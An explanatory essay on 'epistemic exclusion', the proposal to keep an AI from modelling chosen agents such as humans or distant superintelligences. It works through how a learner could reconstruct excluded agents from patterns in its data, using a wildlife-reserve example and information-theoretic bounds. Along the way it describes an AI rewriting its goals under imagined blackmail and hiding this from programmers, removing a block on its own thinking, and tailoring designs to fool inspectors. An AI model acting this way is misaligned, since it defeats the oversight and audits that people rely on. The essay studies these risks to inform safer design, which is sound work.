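# Inferring excluded agents from unexplained regularities in an AI's data

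## Why designers would keep an AI from modelling some agents

Epistemic exclusion is a proposed limit on what an AI knows about the world. In *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a hypothetical AI that predicts most of the world well but is designed to have no model of some chosen part of it, or to use only a restricted class of models for that part, too narrow to give the best predictions the AI could otherwise make. He adds that if the limit is reflectively stable, meaning that the AI would keep it when revising its own design, then the AI also does not want to model what it leaves out. According to him, nobody had investigated how to build a stable limit of this kind, and *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a capable AI would notice the block and remove it.

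Yudkowsky's practical cases concern agents, meaning beings or systems that choose what they do in pursuit of goals. He mentions humans modelled in too much detail, and superintelligences (minds far more capable than any human's) in distant alien civilizations. The agents a designer leaves out are the excluded agents, and the hypotheses the AI may still use are the permitted models. An excluded agent can still affect what the AI observes, and a capable learner may infer the agent from those effects.

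### Distant superintelligences

Arbital was a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI alignment. Its article *Modeling distant superintelligences* gives four ways in which merely thinking about such minds could go wrong. One is that an AI trying to predict what a hostile superintelligence would do may end up running something that amounts to one, and the simulated mind may then break out of the part of the AI that runs it. Another is blackmail, in which the AI works out that an imagined paperclip maximizer (the stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal) would do something terrible unless the AI immediately rewrites its own goals to match and hides the change from its programmers. A third is that a detailed enough model of an alien civilization might contain beings whose treatment matters morally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called wronging such beings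 inside a computation mindcrime.

The fourth danger is coercion of the AI's causal explanations. Some proposed designs give an AI preferences about the causes of what it senses. For example, an AI that receives keystrokes might care about what the programmers who typed them really wanted. Suppose a superintelligence somewhere runs a great many copies of such an AI, all receiving the same keystrokes. An AI that cannot tell itself apart from the copies may conclude that it is probably one of them and that its keystrokes probably come from whoever runs the simulation, in which case its preferences now refer to the simulator.

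Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016) sets out what this attack requires. The AI must reason about the causes of its sensations, and its preferences must be of a kind that a change in its beliefs can redirect. It must also expect distant superintelligences to care about our region of the universe and to follow a logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as though its choice also determined what any accurate model of it will choose. The superintelligence sends no signal, and it need not even run the copies if a bluff would work. The immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, so barring the AI from modelling distant superintelligences looks like a remedy, because they would then have no way to influence it.

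Readers disputed the danger in replies below the entry. One argued that an AI convinced it was in a simulation would keep making wrong predictions, and after the hundredth failure should learn to drop the idea. The response was that the superintelligence might really run its million copies, in which case the belief would not be an error and a process that removes false beliefs would not remove it. Another reader doubted that existing techniques would produce an AI so sure it was being simulated, which seems the better objection, since the attack depends on that confidence. Part of Arbital's case is that no known task requires a limited AI, one short of full autonomy, to think about distant superintelligences, so the designer loses little by forbidding it.

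### Human minds

A ban on modelling people would reduce an AI's usefulness far more. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that carries out limited tasks and may model minds only with types of model that its designers have approved in advance. It could understand materials and machines very well and still have only a rough idea of people. The hope is that the AI would not create conscious models of humans, would not know enough psychology to manipulate its programmers, and would find it somewhat harder to improve itself. The entry concedes that the restriction is very severe, and a commenter below it doubts that anyone would accept the loss of usefulness.

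Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that an AI's work is harder to audit if the AI models people, whether or not those models are conscious. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design in a sandbox before they build it. A design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design if the AI has no model of people, but an AI with such a model may have fitted the design to the inspectors' judgement, which makes the audit less independent of what it checks. Kumar and Garrabrant also think that a system with accurate models of people is very close, among possible designs, to one that uses those models to manipulate people, so an ordinary programming error could do more damage. They also mention the risk that a system which predicts goal-seeking creatures will develop goal-seeking parts of its own, but judge the increase in this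 risk to be small.

Yudkowsky later covered both the aliens and the humans with one rule, that an AI should preferably model no minds. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) announces a list of design principles, including this one, that he was writing for a work of fiction. Another user reposted the list as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. In one of its scenarios, an AI tasked with filling a cauldron begins to suspect that it is in a box built by hostile aliens, who will give it the worst possible score unless it fills the cauldron in a way that influences its operators. Several other safeguards should keep this from being fatal, but an AI that models no minds would never form the suspicion. Under a companion principle, "domaining", the AI should learn only what its task needs and think about separate subjects separately.

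### Why agents are hard to leave out

Few subjects are separate from all others, because most facts are linked to many other facts. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky gives the examples of an AI that knows everything except what is in your basement and a mathematician who never learns whether 333 is prime. He expects many naive designs to fail because the AI builds something that is not technically a model of the excluded thing but plays the same role, which improves its predictions about everything else. A stand-in for excluded agents is an internal variable that fills their role in the AI's predictions without being labelled as them.

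The links differ enormously in strength, so a designer can hope that some are too weak for an AI to use. In Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), a geologist looks at a pebble and sees at once that it cannot have come from the beach its owner names. A penny on Earth also affects the Moon, but the essay calculates the resulting acceleration at about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, far too small for any astronomer to tell whether the penny landed heads or tails.

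Humans are hard to keep out of an AI's models. Even a task as abstract as solving puzzles carries some information about the people who set the puzzles, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out, and a transit system is designed for human passengers. *Behaviorist genie* therefore requires a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human, including when it models something that humans have only partly affected, which covers a great deal on Earth.

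Aliens look easier to exclude than humans because no one has seen any, and the same entry suggests that removing them might leave the rest of the AI's model undisturbed, but their absence still needs an explanation. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that a universe so large and old shows no sign of other civilizations. An AI that studies it like any other scientific question has to consider where civilizations arise, what becomes of them and whether some are hiding. Arbital names this as a question that would lead a sufficiently advanced AI to the forbidden subject without prompting. A designer who excludes aliens therefore has to deal mainly with the AI's reasoning about why no aliens have been seen, whereas the main problem with excluding humans is their effects on the data.

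### A reserve without poachers

In a hypothetical example, an AI predicts animal movements in a wildlife reserve, and its designers have deleted every mention of poachers from the records. Poachers are present on half the nights. On those nights each herd flees with probability 0.6, and on the other nights with probability 0.4. The herds do not react to each other.

Over all nights, then, a herd flees half the time. If the two herds' behaviour were unrelated, both would flee on 25% of nights. In fact both flee on 36% of poacher nights (0.6 × 0.6) and 16% of the others (0.4 × 0.4), which averages to 26%. The extra percentage point is a correlation, so knowing whether one herd fled slightly changes the probability that the other did. The correlation disappears if we look only at poacher nights, or only at the other nights. Statisticians call this conditional independence, because the herds'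 behaviour is independent given whether poachers came. The presence of poachers is a latent variable, a quantity that influences the data but is not recorded in them.

Real herds reveal poachers in much this way. In *Timely poacher detection and localization using sentinel animal movement*, de Knegt, Eikelboom and colleagues (2021) put sensors on 138 zebra, wildebeest, eland and impala in a fenced part of a South African reserve, where park staff staged 57 intrusions over seven months. Their classifier's average precision was only 46% when it labelled single animals as calm or disturbed. By pooling the animals, the researchers distinguished intrusions from quiet periods with 86.1% accuracy from movement data alone. Speed alone was not very informative, since animals sometimes run for ordinary reasons. The useful signal was departure from normal behaviour for the season, hour and habitat.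 But the researchers trained their system on examples they had marked as intrusions, so the study shows that the movements contain the information but does not show that a learner who had never heard of poachers would find it.

For such a learner the exclusion fails in stages:

1. The excluded agents affect the data. Any statistical effect they have on data the AI still receives is a trace. In the reserve, the trace is the herds' slight tendency to flee on the same nights.
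2. The permitted models predict badly. If they allow the herds no common cause, the best of them expects both herds to flee on 25% of nights and is wrong by a point. What remains of the data after the best permitted model has made its predictions is the residual.
3. The learner notices that the residual has a pattern.
4. It posits a hidden cause, some unrecorded condition that makes a night good or bad for all the herds at once.
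5. It takes that cause for an agent, something that picks its nights and could pick others.
6. It acts on the belief, for instance by planning around what the intruders will do next.

The learner's recovery of the excluded hypothesis is its reconstruction, which can go as far as an identified agent that figures in the AI's plans or stop at a noticed anomaly. Nothing forces a learner from one stage to the next. Thunderstorms on half the nights could produce the same figures, and so could lions. (The fenced area in the South African study held no predators, so the researchers did not have to tell people from lions.)

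Whether a learner infers a hidden cause from a pattern depends on how probable it considered such a cause before seeing the data (the prior) and on how strongly the data favour it. *Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains that the new odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds.

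A ranger who knows about the poachers starts each night at even odds that they have come. A herd is 1.5 times as likely to flee if they have, so a fleeing herd gives 0.58 bits of evidence for poachers, and a herd that stays put gives the same amount against. If eight herds out of ten flee, the ranger has a net 3.5 bits and odds of about 11 to 1 that poachers are there. The AI has to work out whether the herds share any hidden cause at all, which is harder. With two herds, a night on which both flee is 0.26/0.25 times as probable if they share a cause as if they don't, which gives 0.06 bits of evidence for one. A night on which only one flees gives almost exactly that much evidence against.

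It takes many bits of evidence to make an improbable hypothesis likely. In a worked example on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Yudkowsky's essays, a lottery ticket starts with odds of 131,115,984 to 1 against it, and 28 bits bring it only to about 2 to 1 in favour. A designer could go further and give the poacher hypothesis a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. This rules out the hypothesis only as the designer worded it. The hypothesis "some nights are bad" makes the same predictions about the herds and keeps its original prior.

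How much it matters that an unlabelled variable can stand in for an excluded agent depends on why the designer excluded the agent. Blackmail and coerced explanations require the AI to believe in an agent and act on that belief, so an AI that leaves the regularity unexplained is safe from both. Mindcrime and the escape of a simulated superintelligence can happen as soon as the AI runs a detailed enough model, whatever it does afterwards. An audit can lose its independence even earlier. If an AI that designs transit systems has an unlabelled variable that tracks what inspectors approve of, it can fit its designs to their preferences without ever representing an inspector as a person.

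## Deciding what is excluded and what would count as inferring it

Before anyone can judge whether an exclusion holds, its designer has to decide where in the system to put it and how much the AI may infer before the exclusion counts as broken. The exclusion can apply to the training data, to the hypotheses the AI may use, or to what the AI has reason to think about.

### Where to put the limit

Deleting every mention of poachers from the reserve's records removes the word itself and any description of what poachers hunt or how they get in. Traces of their activity remain, because a log of when each herd ran doesn't mention poachers. The AI can still hypothesize that poachers exist, but it has to do so without those descriptions. Choosing different data may be more effective than editing the old data. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a rule-based, program-generated virtual world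 to be much less likely to develop models of people than an AI trained on human-made text and video.

A limit on hypotheses restricts what the AI may conclude from its data without changing the data. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* sketches two ways to do this. In the first, an AI that can modify itself has an internal detector that notices when a problem is turning into one about minds and hands it to a set of approved models. Anything the detector fails to recognise remains unrestricted. If the aim is to avoid mindcrime, the detector has to certify that a computation is not a person, across the whole range of hypotheses and without loopholes, while still passing enough harmless computations for the AI to work. In the second, the AI does not improve itself, its designers understand its algorithms, and people approve each new subject before the AI models it. They would never approve distant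 superintelligences as a subject. According to the page, this could mostly work if the AI never bypasses the list of approved subjects, even by accident, but the checking could be endless because the AI might try to open a new human-modelling subject every second.

An AI might also be able to model the excluded agents but have no reason to. Arbital holds that keeping aliens out of an AI's thoughts requires removing the incentive to think about them as well as the question itself. Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures* says that a general method for removing such incentives would simplify many problems if anyone had one. Without one, the AI can still model the agents, and a new reason to think about them can lead it to do so. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines such a case, in which an AI discovers the block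 on its thinking, suspects that the aliens put it there, and removes it to make sure that its creators are who they appear to be. The post concedes that there are obvious objections to generalising from this single case. A more ordinary weakness is that limiting motives has no effect on a model trained purely to predict, because training changes the model in whatever direction lowers its error, whether or not the result has any motive to think about poachers.

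### The basement and the number 333

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that must not know what is in your basement. He doesn't specify the contents, so suppose there is an old freezer. The AI predicts your electricity use, shopping and meals. Your metered electricity use rises every forty minutes, day and night. You buy more meat than the kitchen fridge could hold, and you sometimes leave the kitchen and come back with frozen peas.

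The AI could predict each of these from its own history, but it does better with one shared quantity, something like the amount of frozen food in the house. A big shopping trip raises it, and a higher value means fewer trips to the butcher next month. This quantity has no location or label, but if the power fails for two days, the AI will predict a bad smell and a large purchase of meat, just as it would if it knew about the freezer. The quantity stands in for the freezer, and deleting it would make the AI worse at predicting your shopping, which the designer wanted it to predict.

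Yudkowsky gives the example of a good mathematician who never learns whether 333 is prime. Casting out nines, an old way of checking sums, relies on the fact that a whole number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. Since 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, the number 333 is a multiple of 9 and therefore not prime. The designer could forbid the procedure for this one number, but the mathematician could still find a factor of 3 by writing 333 as 3 × (100 + 10 + 1). If the designer forbids that too, 9 × 37 also gives 333. The mathematician could also use elimination. There are exactly 68 primes below 340, so anyone who knows that total and can list 68 without using 333 can conclude that 333 is not prime. Each prohibition removes some arithmetic that the mathematician needs elsewhere.

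An AI infers the freezer's existence from data, so a designer could at least weaken the inference by withholding the meter readings and shopping receipts. Withholding every sentence written about 333 would not help, because the AI could still work out the answer from the rules of arithmetic. Poachers are like the freezer in that an AI would infer their existence from data. Distant superintelligences are closer to the 333 case because an AI would infer their existence by argument, so filtering the data cannot be the main defence against them.

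### Three kinds of learner

How easily a stand-in arises depends on what hypotheses the learner can construct. The simplest learner has a fixed list of hypotheses and can only shift its confidence among them. If every hypothesis treats the herds as independent, the learner settles on whichever one predicts least badly and never corrects the error. A ranger examining the residual might see that something is wrong, but none of the learner's hypotheses can represent the problem.

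A rich list is much less safe than a short one, even if the forbidden hypothesis has a prior of zero. *JFK was not assassinated: prior probability zero events* describes an agent that assigns zero probability to President Kennedy's assassination. At first it explains the films and the body as the work of a vast conspiracy. After failing for a long time to expose the conspirators, it comes to expect that new evidence will also point to an assassination, because people who have faked everything so well will presumably continue. Eventually it may settle on a single undetectable miracle, and by then its forecasts are almost the same as everyone else's, even though it still gives the assassination zero probability. Along the way, it also comes to believe in very capable conspirators whom its designer never thought to exclude, which is a bad outcome if the designer was worried about hostile agents.

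A learner that can add latent variables does not need the right entry on its list. In the reserve, it can posit a switch that is on for half the nights and affects the herds exactly as the poachers do. But a switch that is on for one night in ten fits the records of two herds equally well, if each herd flees with probability 0.8 when it is on and about 0.47 when it is off. Records of two herds can therefore show that the herds share a cause but not how often it operates. With a third herd, the predictions differ slightly. All three herds flee on 14.0% of nights if the switch is on for half the nights, and on about 14.3% if it is on for one night in ten.

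The most general learner is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, so they include the poacher hypothesis whether or not anyone thought of it. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of its length, and the learner averages the programs' predictions, shifting weight to those that predict well. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, conclude that such a learner eventually recognises any structure in a sequence, provided that a computable process generated it. According to *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), a typical model with *d* adjustable numbers accumulates an excess error of about (*d*/2) ln *n* after *n* observations, which grows without limit, while the universal learner's total excess stays below a fixed ceiling proportional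 to the length of the shortest program for the true process.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so its relevance depends on how closely real systems resemble it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, think there is evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It finds no general mathematical equivalence between transformers and Solomonoff induction, and the guarantee that Solomonoff induction will reach the true probabilities does not automatically carry over to transformers.

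*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that even a near-copy of the ideal learner can have a severe blind spot. The proof takes an opening sequence that one particular environment always produces, but to which the ideal learner gives a tiny probability *q*. It then replaces the *N* predictions after that opening with coin flips. Weighted by the ideal learner's probabilities, the average damage is at most *qN*, which can be tiny, but in that one environment all *N* predictions are worthless. Because the proof inserts the blind spot by hand, it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one where a designer might want it, around the excluded agents.

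### Why banning a hypothesis by name fails

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a similar problem with actions. Programmers tell an AI to make people happy, find it planning to give them heroin, and add a penalty for that. The AI moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on the list, then to paying humans to administer the heroin. Whatever led the AI to choose the forbidden option also leads it to the most similar permitted one. A learner selects hypotheses for accurate prediction, so it will replace an excluded poacher hypothesis with another program that predicts the herds equally well.

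A universal class always contains substitutes for a banned program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines the universal learner over a list that may contain the same hypothesis many times, and the hypothesis's weight is the sum over all its entries, so removing one entry leaves the others. Falling back on a longer version also adds little to the learner's loss. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains that the learner's total loss exceeds that of any given program by at most that program's complexity in bits. If the shortest remaining substitute is 20 bits longer than the banned program, it starts out about a million times less probable, but the limit on the learner's total loss rises by only 20 bits, however many nights the records cover.

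The designer has no general procedure for identifying every program that makes the poacher hypothesis's predictions, and so cannot use one to ban them all. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of input-output behavior, if some programs have that property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to AI safety.

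The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether its predictions match the poacher model's. For any program, we could write a new one that runs it first and, once it finishes, makes the poacher model's predictions. The new program matches the poacher model exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

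Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out. The theorem also concerns only what a program does, not properties of its written form, such as its length, which are easy to check. Mindcrime depends on what happens inside the computation. Two programs could make identical predictions even though only one contains a simulated person, so the theorem does not settle whether a designer could screen for mindcrime.

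A perfect checker would not solve the designer's problem either. If it removed every program that makes the right predictions about the herds, the AI would have to make wrong ones. And a program that predicts 26.001% where the poacher hypothesis predicts 26% would pass the checker and predict almost as accurately.

### Restricting the class

The obvious reply is to stop using a universal class. Arbital's article on blocked strategies recommends letting an AI work only inside approved categories, and notes that in a domain as small as noughts and crosses, a designer can check every square to be sure none is a near-equivalent of the centre. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give a general version of this reply in response to Rice's theorem. They propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be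 aligned, and requiring every system to halt, so that the construction guarantees alignment and nobody has to test an arbitrary program.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about one finite system does not extend to the versions the system later turns itself into, and that even the single proof may take an impractical amount of computation. The first objection is serious for an AI that rewrites itself. Only the second applies to a model that its developers keep fixed.

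Restricting the class can reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on which class is chosen. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with two sets of 361 functions each, one of straight lines and the other of cubics. If the true rule is that the output equals the input, the set of lines contains it, while the set of cubics fails to fit most samples of three or more points. In the reserve, a class without common causes misestimates how often both herds flee by one percentage point. If poachers made each herd flee with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, and each herd fled with probability 0.1 on other nights, both would flee on 41% of nights, and the same class would be wrong by 16 points.

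One compromise would be for the designer to permit a single hidden switch whose setting on any night is independent of earlier nights and of anything the rangers do. Models with such a switch predict the herds' joint behaviour perfectly in the example, but they cannot represent an intruder who avoids last night's patrol route. The designer would still have to stop other parts of the system from recording the switch's settings and looking for patterns in them. Arbital says designers of such an AI would need to prevent this sort of spillover.

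### Grades of reconstruction

Whether this compromise is acceptable depends on how much inference the designer can tolerate. Yudkowsky expects that most practical reasons for an exclusion require only a "good enough" level of exclusion, not complete ignorance of the excluded part combined with perfect prediction of everything else. A designer can use the grades below to state that level.

| Grade | What the learner has | In the reserve |
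|---|---|---|
| Anomaly noticed | A record that its errors have a pattern | Both herds flee together slightly too often |
| Unnamed variable added | A hidden quantity that predicts the pattern | Some nights are bad for all herds |
| Number and place of sources estimated | A count of the causes, or a rough position for each | Two disturbances, one near the eastern fence |
| Cause taken for an agent | A model that predicts the cause from what it is trying to achieve | The disturbance keeps away from patrols and close to rhinos |
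| Agent identified | A match with the excluded class | The disturbances are people hunting rhinos |
| Belief used in planning | Choices that depend on what the agent will do | The AI moves the rhinos before the hunters are likely to return |

A learner can skip grades. It might conclude that an agent is at work without any idea where. It can also plan around an unnamed variable, such as by keeping tourists indoors on bad nights, without believing that the cause is an agent. The last grade therefore requires that the AI's choices depend on a belief about the agent, not merely on something correlated with the agent.

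The South African study shows roughly how much a learner could infer from data in a real reserve. In a fenced area of 12 square kilometres, de Knegt and colleagues located 54.2% of the intrusions they detected to within 500 metres, and 20.8% to within 100 metres. They also write that they lack the knowledge and data to separate the effects of humans on wild animals from those of predators, so identifying the agent from the animals' movements alone would be harder than locating it.

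On this scale, the audit of the transit system can fail at the unnamed-variable grade, whereas blackmail requires the last grade. Manipulating people usually requires a grade between these, because the AI has to predict how they will react to its actions, which normally means treating them as agents.

Coerced explanations become dangerous slightly earlier than blackmail, as soon as the AI believes that a distant superintelligence probably causes its keystrokes. Its ordinary planning then does the damage, without the AI considering a bargain. Arbital expresses hope for alarms that go off when the AI begins to imagine distant superintelligences imagining how to hack it, and caution about designs in which a belief alone can cause a catastrophe. For this danger, the designer should treat the AI's identification of such a superintelligence as the failure and not wait for evidence of planning.

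The risks of mindcrime and of a simulated mind escaping depend on how detailed a model is, which the grades do not measure. An AI could correctly identify poachers and represent them with just three numbers, which would wrong nobody. It could also compute an unnamed variable by running something very like a person. A designer worried about these risks has to limit detail as well as set a grade.

Whether the exclusion has worked therefore depends on why the designer excluded poachers. Suppose the AI has inferred only two disturbances near the eastern fence. The exclusion has worked if its purpose was to stop the AI from making plans about people. But if the designer wanted to avoid telling poachers how much their movements reveal, and the reserve publishes the AI's forecasts, it has already failed.

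## Estimating how much evidence the excluded agents leave

Once a designer has decided which grade of reconstruction to prevent, they can check whether the AI could reach that grade from its data. The reserve, with poachers on half the nights and flight probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, is simple enough to work through exactly.

### Tracing the paths

The estimate starts with a diagram that has an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects and marks the quantities recorded in the AI's data. In the reserve, arrows run from the poachers to each herd, to the vultures that gather over a carcass, and to the rangers' overtime, which affects the fuel bill. Every chain of arrows from the poachers to a recorded quantity may leave evidence of them in the data, while an agent with no outgoing arrows leaves none. If the overtime column is deleted but the fuel bill stays, the fuel bill can still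 contain evidence of the poachers.

Some records help predict the agents even though the agents do not affect those records. If poachers prefer moonlit nights, a lunar calendar helps predict when they will come. The calendar is not a trace of the poachers and could not by itself show that they exist, but an AI that combines it with the herds' movements would see that the herds flee more often under a bright moon. The diagram should therefore include whatever influences both the agents and the records.

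### A ceiling for every learner

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let V be whether poachers came on a given night and Y be what the data record about that night. Then

I(V; Y) = Σ p(v, y) log₂ [ p(v, y) / (p(v) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of values. It is zero if V and Y are independent. If V is a yes-or-no matter that starts at even odds, it can be at most one bit. One herd's behaviour carries 0.029 bits a night about the poachers.

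If an AI learns about the poachers only through Y, then by the data-processing inequality its guess about them has no more mutual information with V than Y has, whatever method it uses. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) uses this inequality as the usual first step in proving that a task is impossible for every algorithm. Y has to include everything that reaches the AI, so a designer who counts the herd records but omits the training text will set the upper bound too low.

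Fano's inequality converts the ceiling into a minimum error rate. For a yes-or-no question at even odds, an error rate *e* requires at least 1 − H(*e*) bits of information, where H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). With 0.029 bits, *e* cannot be below 0.4. A ranger reaches that limit by guessing "poachers" whenever the herd flees, and even a superintelligence with the same record could not do better. Ten herds carry at most ten times as much information, because the herds react independently once we know whether poachers came, so accuracy cannot exceed about 81%. The best rule is to go with the majority of herds and toss a coin for ties, which is right on 73% of nights.

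When there are *M* equally likely answers, the error rate is at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ *M*. Suppose the poachers always camp in the same one of 1,024 ravines. Naming the right ravine nine times out of ten takes at least 8 bits. If each night's records carry at most 0.05 bits about the camp, reaching that accuracy takes at least 160 nights of records.

A real learner may infer far less than the ceiling allows. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Shannon's information theory, from which these bounds come, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper gives the example of a strong pseudorandom generator, whose output no practical algorithm can distinguish from coin flips without the secret seed. Similarly, a recording of the poachers' encrypted radio calls could have high mutual information with their plans and still be useless to the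 AI.

Computation can also produce a great deal that is not evidence about actual agents. Finzi and colleagues mention AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of its games without any human examples. Similarly, an AI with no data about any actual distant superintelligence might still work out what one would probably want. The ceiling limits what an AI can learn from data about agents that exist, but not what it can derive by reasoning.

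### The evidence gap

Mutual information suits the ranger, who already knows that poachers exist. But an AI that has never considered poachers gets no reason to do so from one herd's record. The herd flees on half the nights, and if the poachers choose their nights independently, the record is indistinguishable from a series of coin flips.

What matters for such an AI is how much better it could predict. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a true distribution *p* to a model *q* is

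D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(x) log₂ [ *p*(x) / *q*(x) ],

the average number of bits per observation by which *p* out-predicts *q* when *p* is true. The evidence gap, D, is the smallest such divergence that any permitted model achieves. For one herd, a fixed rate of 50% matches the truth exactly, so D = 0 even though the record carries 0.029 bits a night about the poachers.

With two herds, the gap is no longer zero. They do the same thing, either both fleeing or both staying, on 52% of nights, while the best model without a common cause expects 50%. The gap is

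D = 0.52 log₂(0.52/0.50) + 0.48 log₂(0.48/0.50) ≈ 0.00115 bits a night.

The gap also limits how well anyone could judge whether the herds share a cause. If both answers start out equally likely, a bound in Scarlett and Cevher implies that *n* nights give at most *n*D/2 bits of information about which is right. Over a year, that is at most 0.21 bits, so by Fano's inequality no test can be right more than 76% of the time. The best possible test, which counts the nights on which the herds agree, would be right about 65% of the time.

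One herd is enough to leave evidence of the poachers if their visits come in runs. Suppose they repeat what they did the previous night with probability 0.9. The herd's bad nights then cluster slightly, and the gap for a model that treats nights as independent is roughly 0.002 bits, which is larger than the earlier gap with two herds. The evidence comes from correlations, which can be between nights as well as between herds.

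In a real reserve nobody knows the true process, so D can't be calculated exactly. A designer can estimate it by training one predictor within the limit and another without it, then subtracting the second's average loss in bits from the first's on data that neither has seen. The estimate will be too low if the unrestricted predictor has missed something, and too high if the restricted one is not the best its class allows.

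### What happens if the true hypothesis is missing

The founding result on learners whose permitted models are all false is from Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Berk showed that, under certain conditions, such a learner's probability ends up inside a limited set of those models. For independent observations, these are the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for models with infinitely many adjustable quantities and gave conditions that determine how fast the learner gets there. In the reserve, an AI with no hypothesis that connects the herds loses 0.00115 bits a night forever.

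The set may contain several models, and Berk gives an example in which the learner's probability never settles among them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a simple case with two permitted models of a coin, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. If the coin is fair, both models are equally wrong, yet 55 heads in 100 tosses favour the 80% model by 20 bits, or about a million to one. High confidence in a permitted model is therefore not evidence that the permitted models are adequate.

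If the AI influences what it observes, the amount of evidence also depends on its actions. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the learner's beliefs then concentrate on the models closest to the truth, given the mix of actions it has been taking. An AI that tracks both herds on one night in ten, and a single herd otherwise, faces a tenth of the gap it would face if it tracked both every night. If it can choose where to send its drones, it may find observations with a much larger gap than any in the designer's sample. A cautious designer should therefore base the estimate on the most informative observation the AI could arrange.

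### The break-even point

Most learners described earlier can still construct the missing hypothesis or something equivalent, so it is improbable rather than absent. Say that it costs K extra bits, meaning that its prior probability is 2⁻ᴷ times that of the best permitted model. Each observation adds D bits in its favour on average. After *n* observations the expected balance of evidence, in bits, is

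*n*D − K,

which reaches zero at *n* = K/D. Before that point the permitted model is ahead, and afterwards the hidden cause is.

On average, with two herds and K = 100, break-even takes about 87,000 nights, or 237 years, and another 8,700 nights would bring the odds to 1,000 to 1. By night 87,000, chance has typically moved the total by about 17 bits in either direction, so break-even could easily come 15,000 nights early or late.

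A designer can also use the formula to limit how much data an AI receives. Ten years of records from two herds yield about 4.2 bits of evidence, which raises the odds of the hidden cause over its rival about 18-fold. That hardly matters if the hidden cause started 100 bits behind. But if a single AI trains on 1,000 reserves with the same pattern, and the 100-bit penalty applies only once, 87 nights of records from each reserve are enough to offset it.

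K is harder to estimate than D. An AI that has read about poaching elsewhere needs fewer bits to specify the idea than one that has to invent it, and "some nights are bad" takes fewer bits than a description of armed men. At K = 20, only 17,000 nights of data from two herds are enough. Getting from bad nights to poachers takes extra bits, which the data may never supply, because the herds' behaviour might fit bad weather equally well. In that case, no number of nights would decide between the two explanations.

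K/D also limits how many nights an ideal learner can keep excluding the agents. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves that a Bayesian mixture's expected total loss can exceed the true model's by only about K bits. A learner that kept predicting as though the herds were independent would lose D bits more than the true model every night, and so would exceed that limit after K/D nights.

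### Real networks take longer

Trained networks show a similar trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of sources, which in one experiment were urns with different mixtures of coloured balls. A network could learn a general rule that works for any urn or memorise the urns in its training data. Memorising takes a more complex program but predicts those urns better. With a moderate number of urns, networks first behaved as though they had learned the general rule, and later as though they had memorised the urns.

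The researchers predicted the switch with a version of the break-even formula in which evidence grows more slowly than the amount of training. It replaces the ideal learner's *n*D with a multiple of *n* raised to a power below one. If that power were one half, doubling K/D would quadruple the wait. With only three fitted numbers, the model matched the networks' predictions closely, with an average R² of 0.97 in the linear regression experiments. Wider networks penalised complexity less and were more likely to memorise, so a designer should expect K to fall as models grow. The experiments involved a choice between two known strategies, which is much simpler than inventing a hidden cause. They therefore support the shape of the formula better than any particular waiting time.

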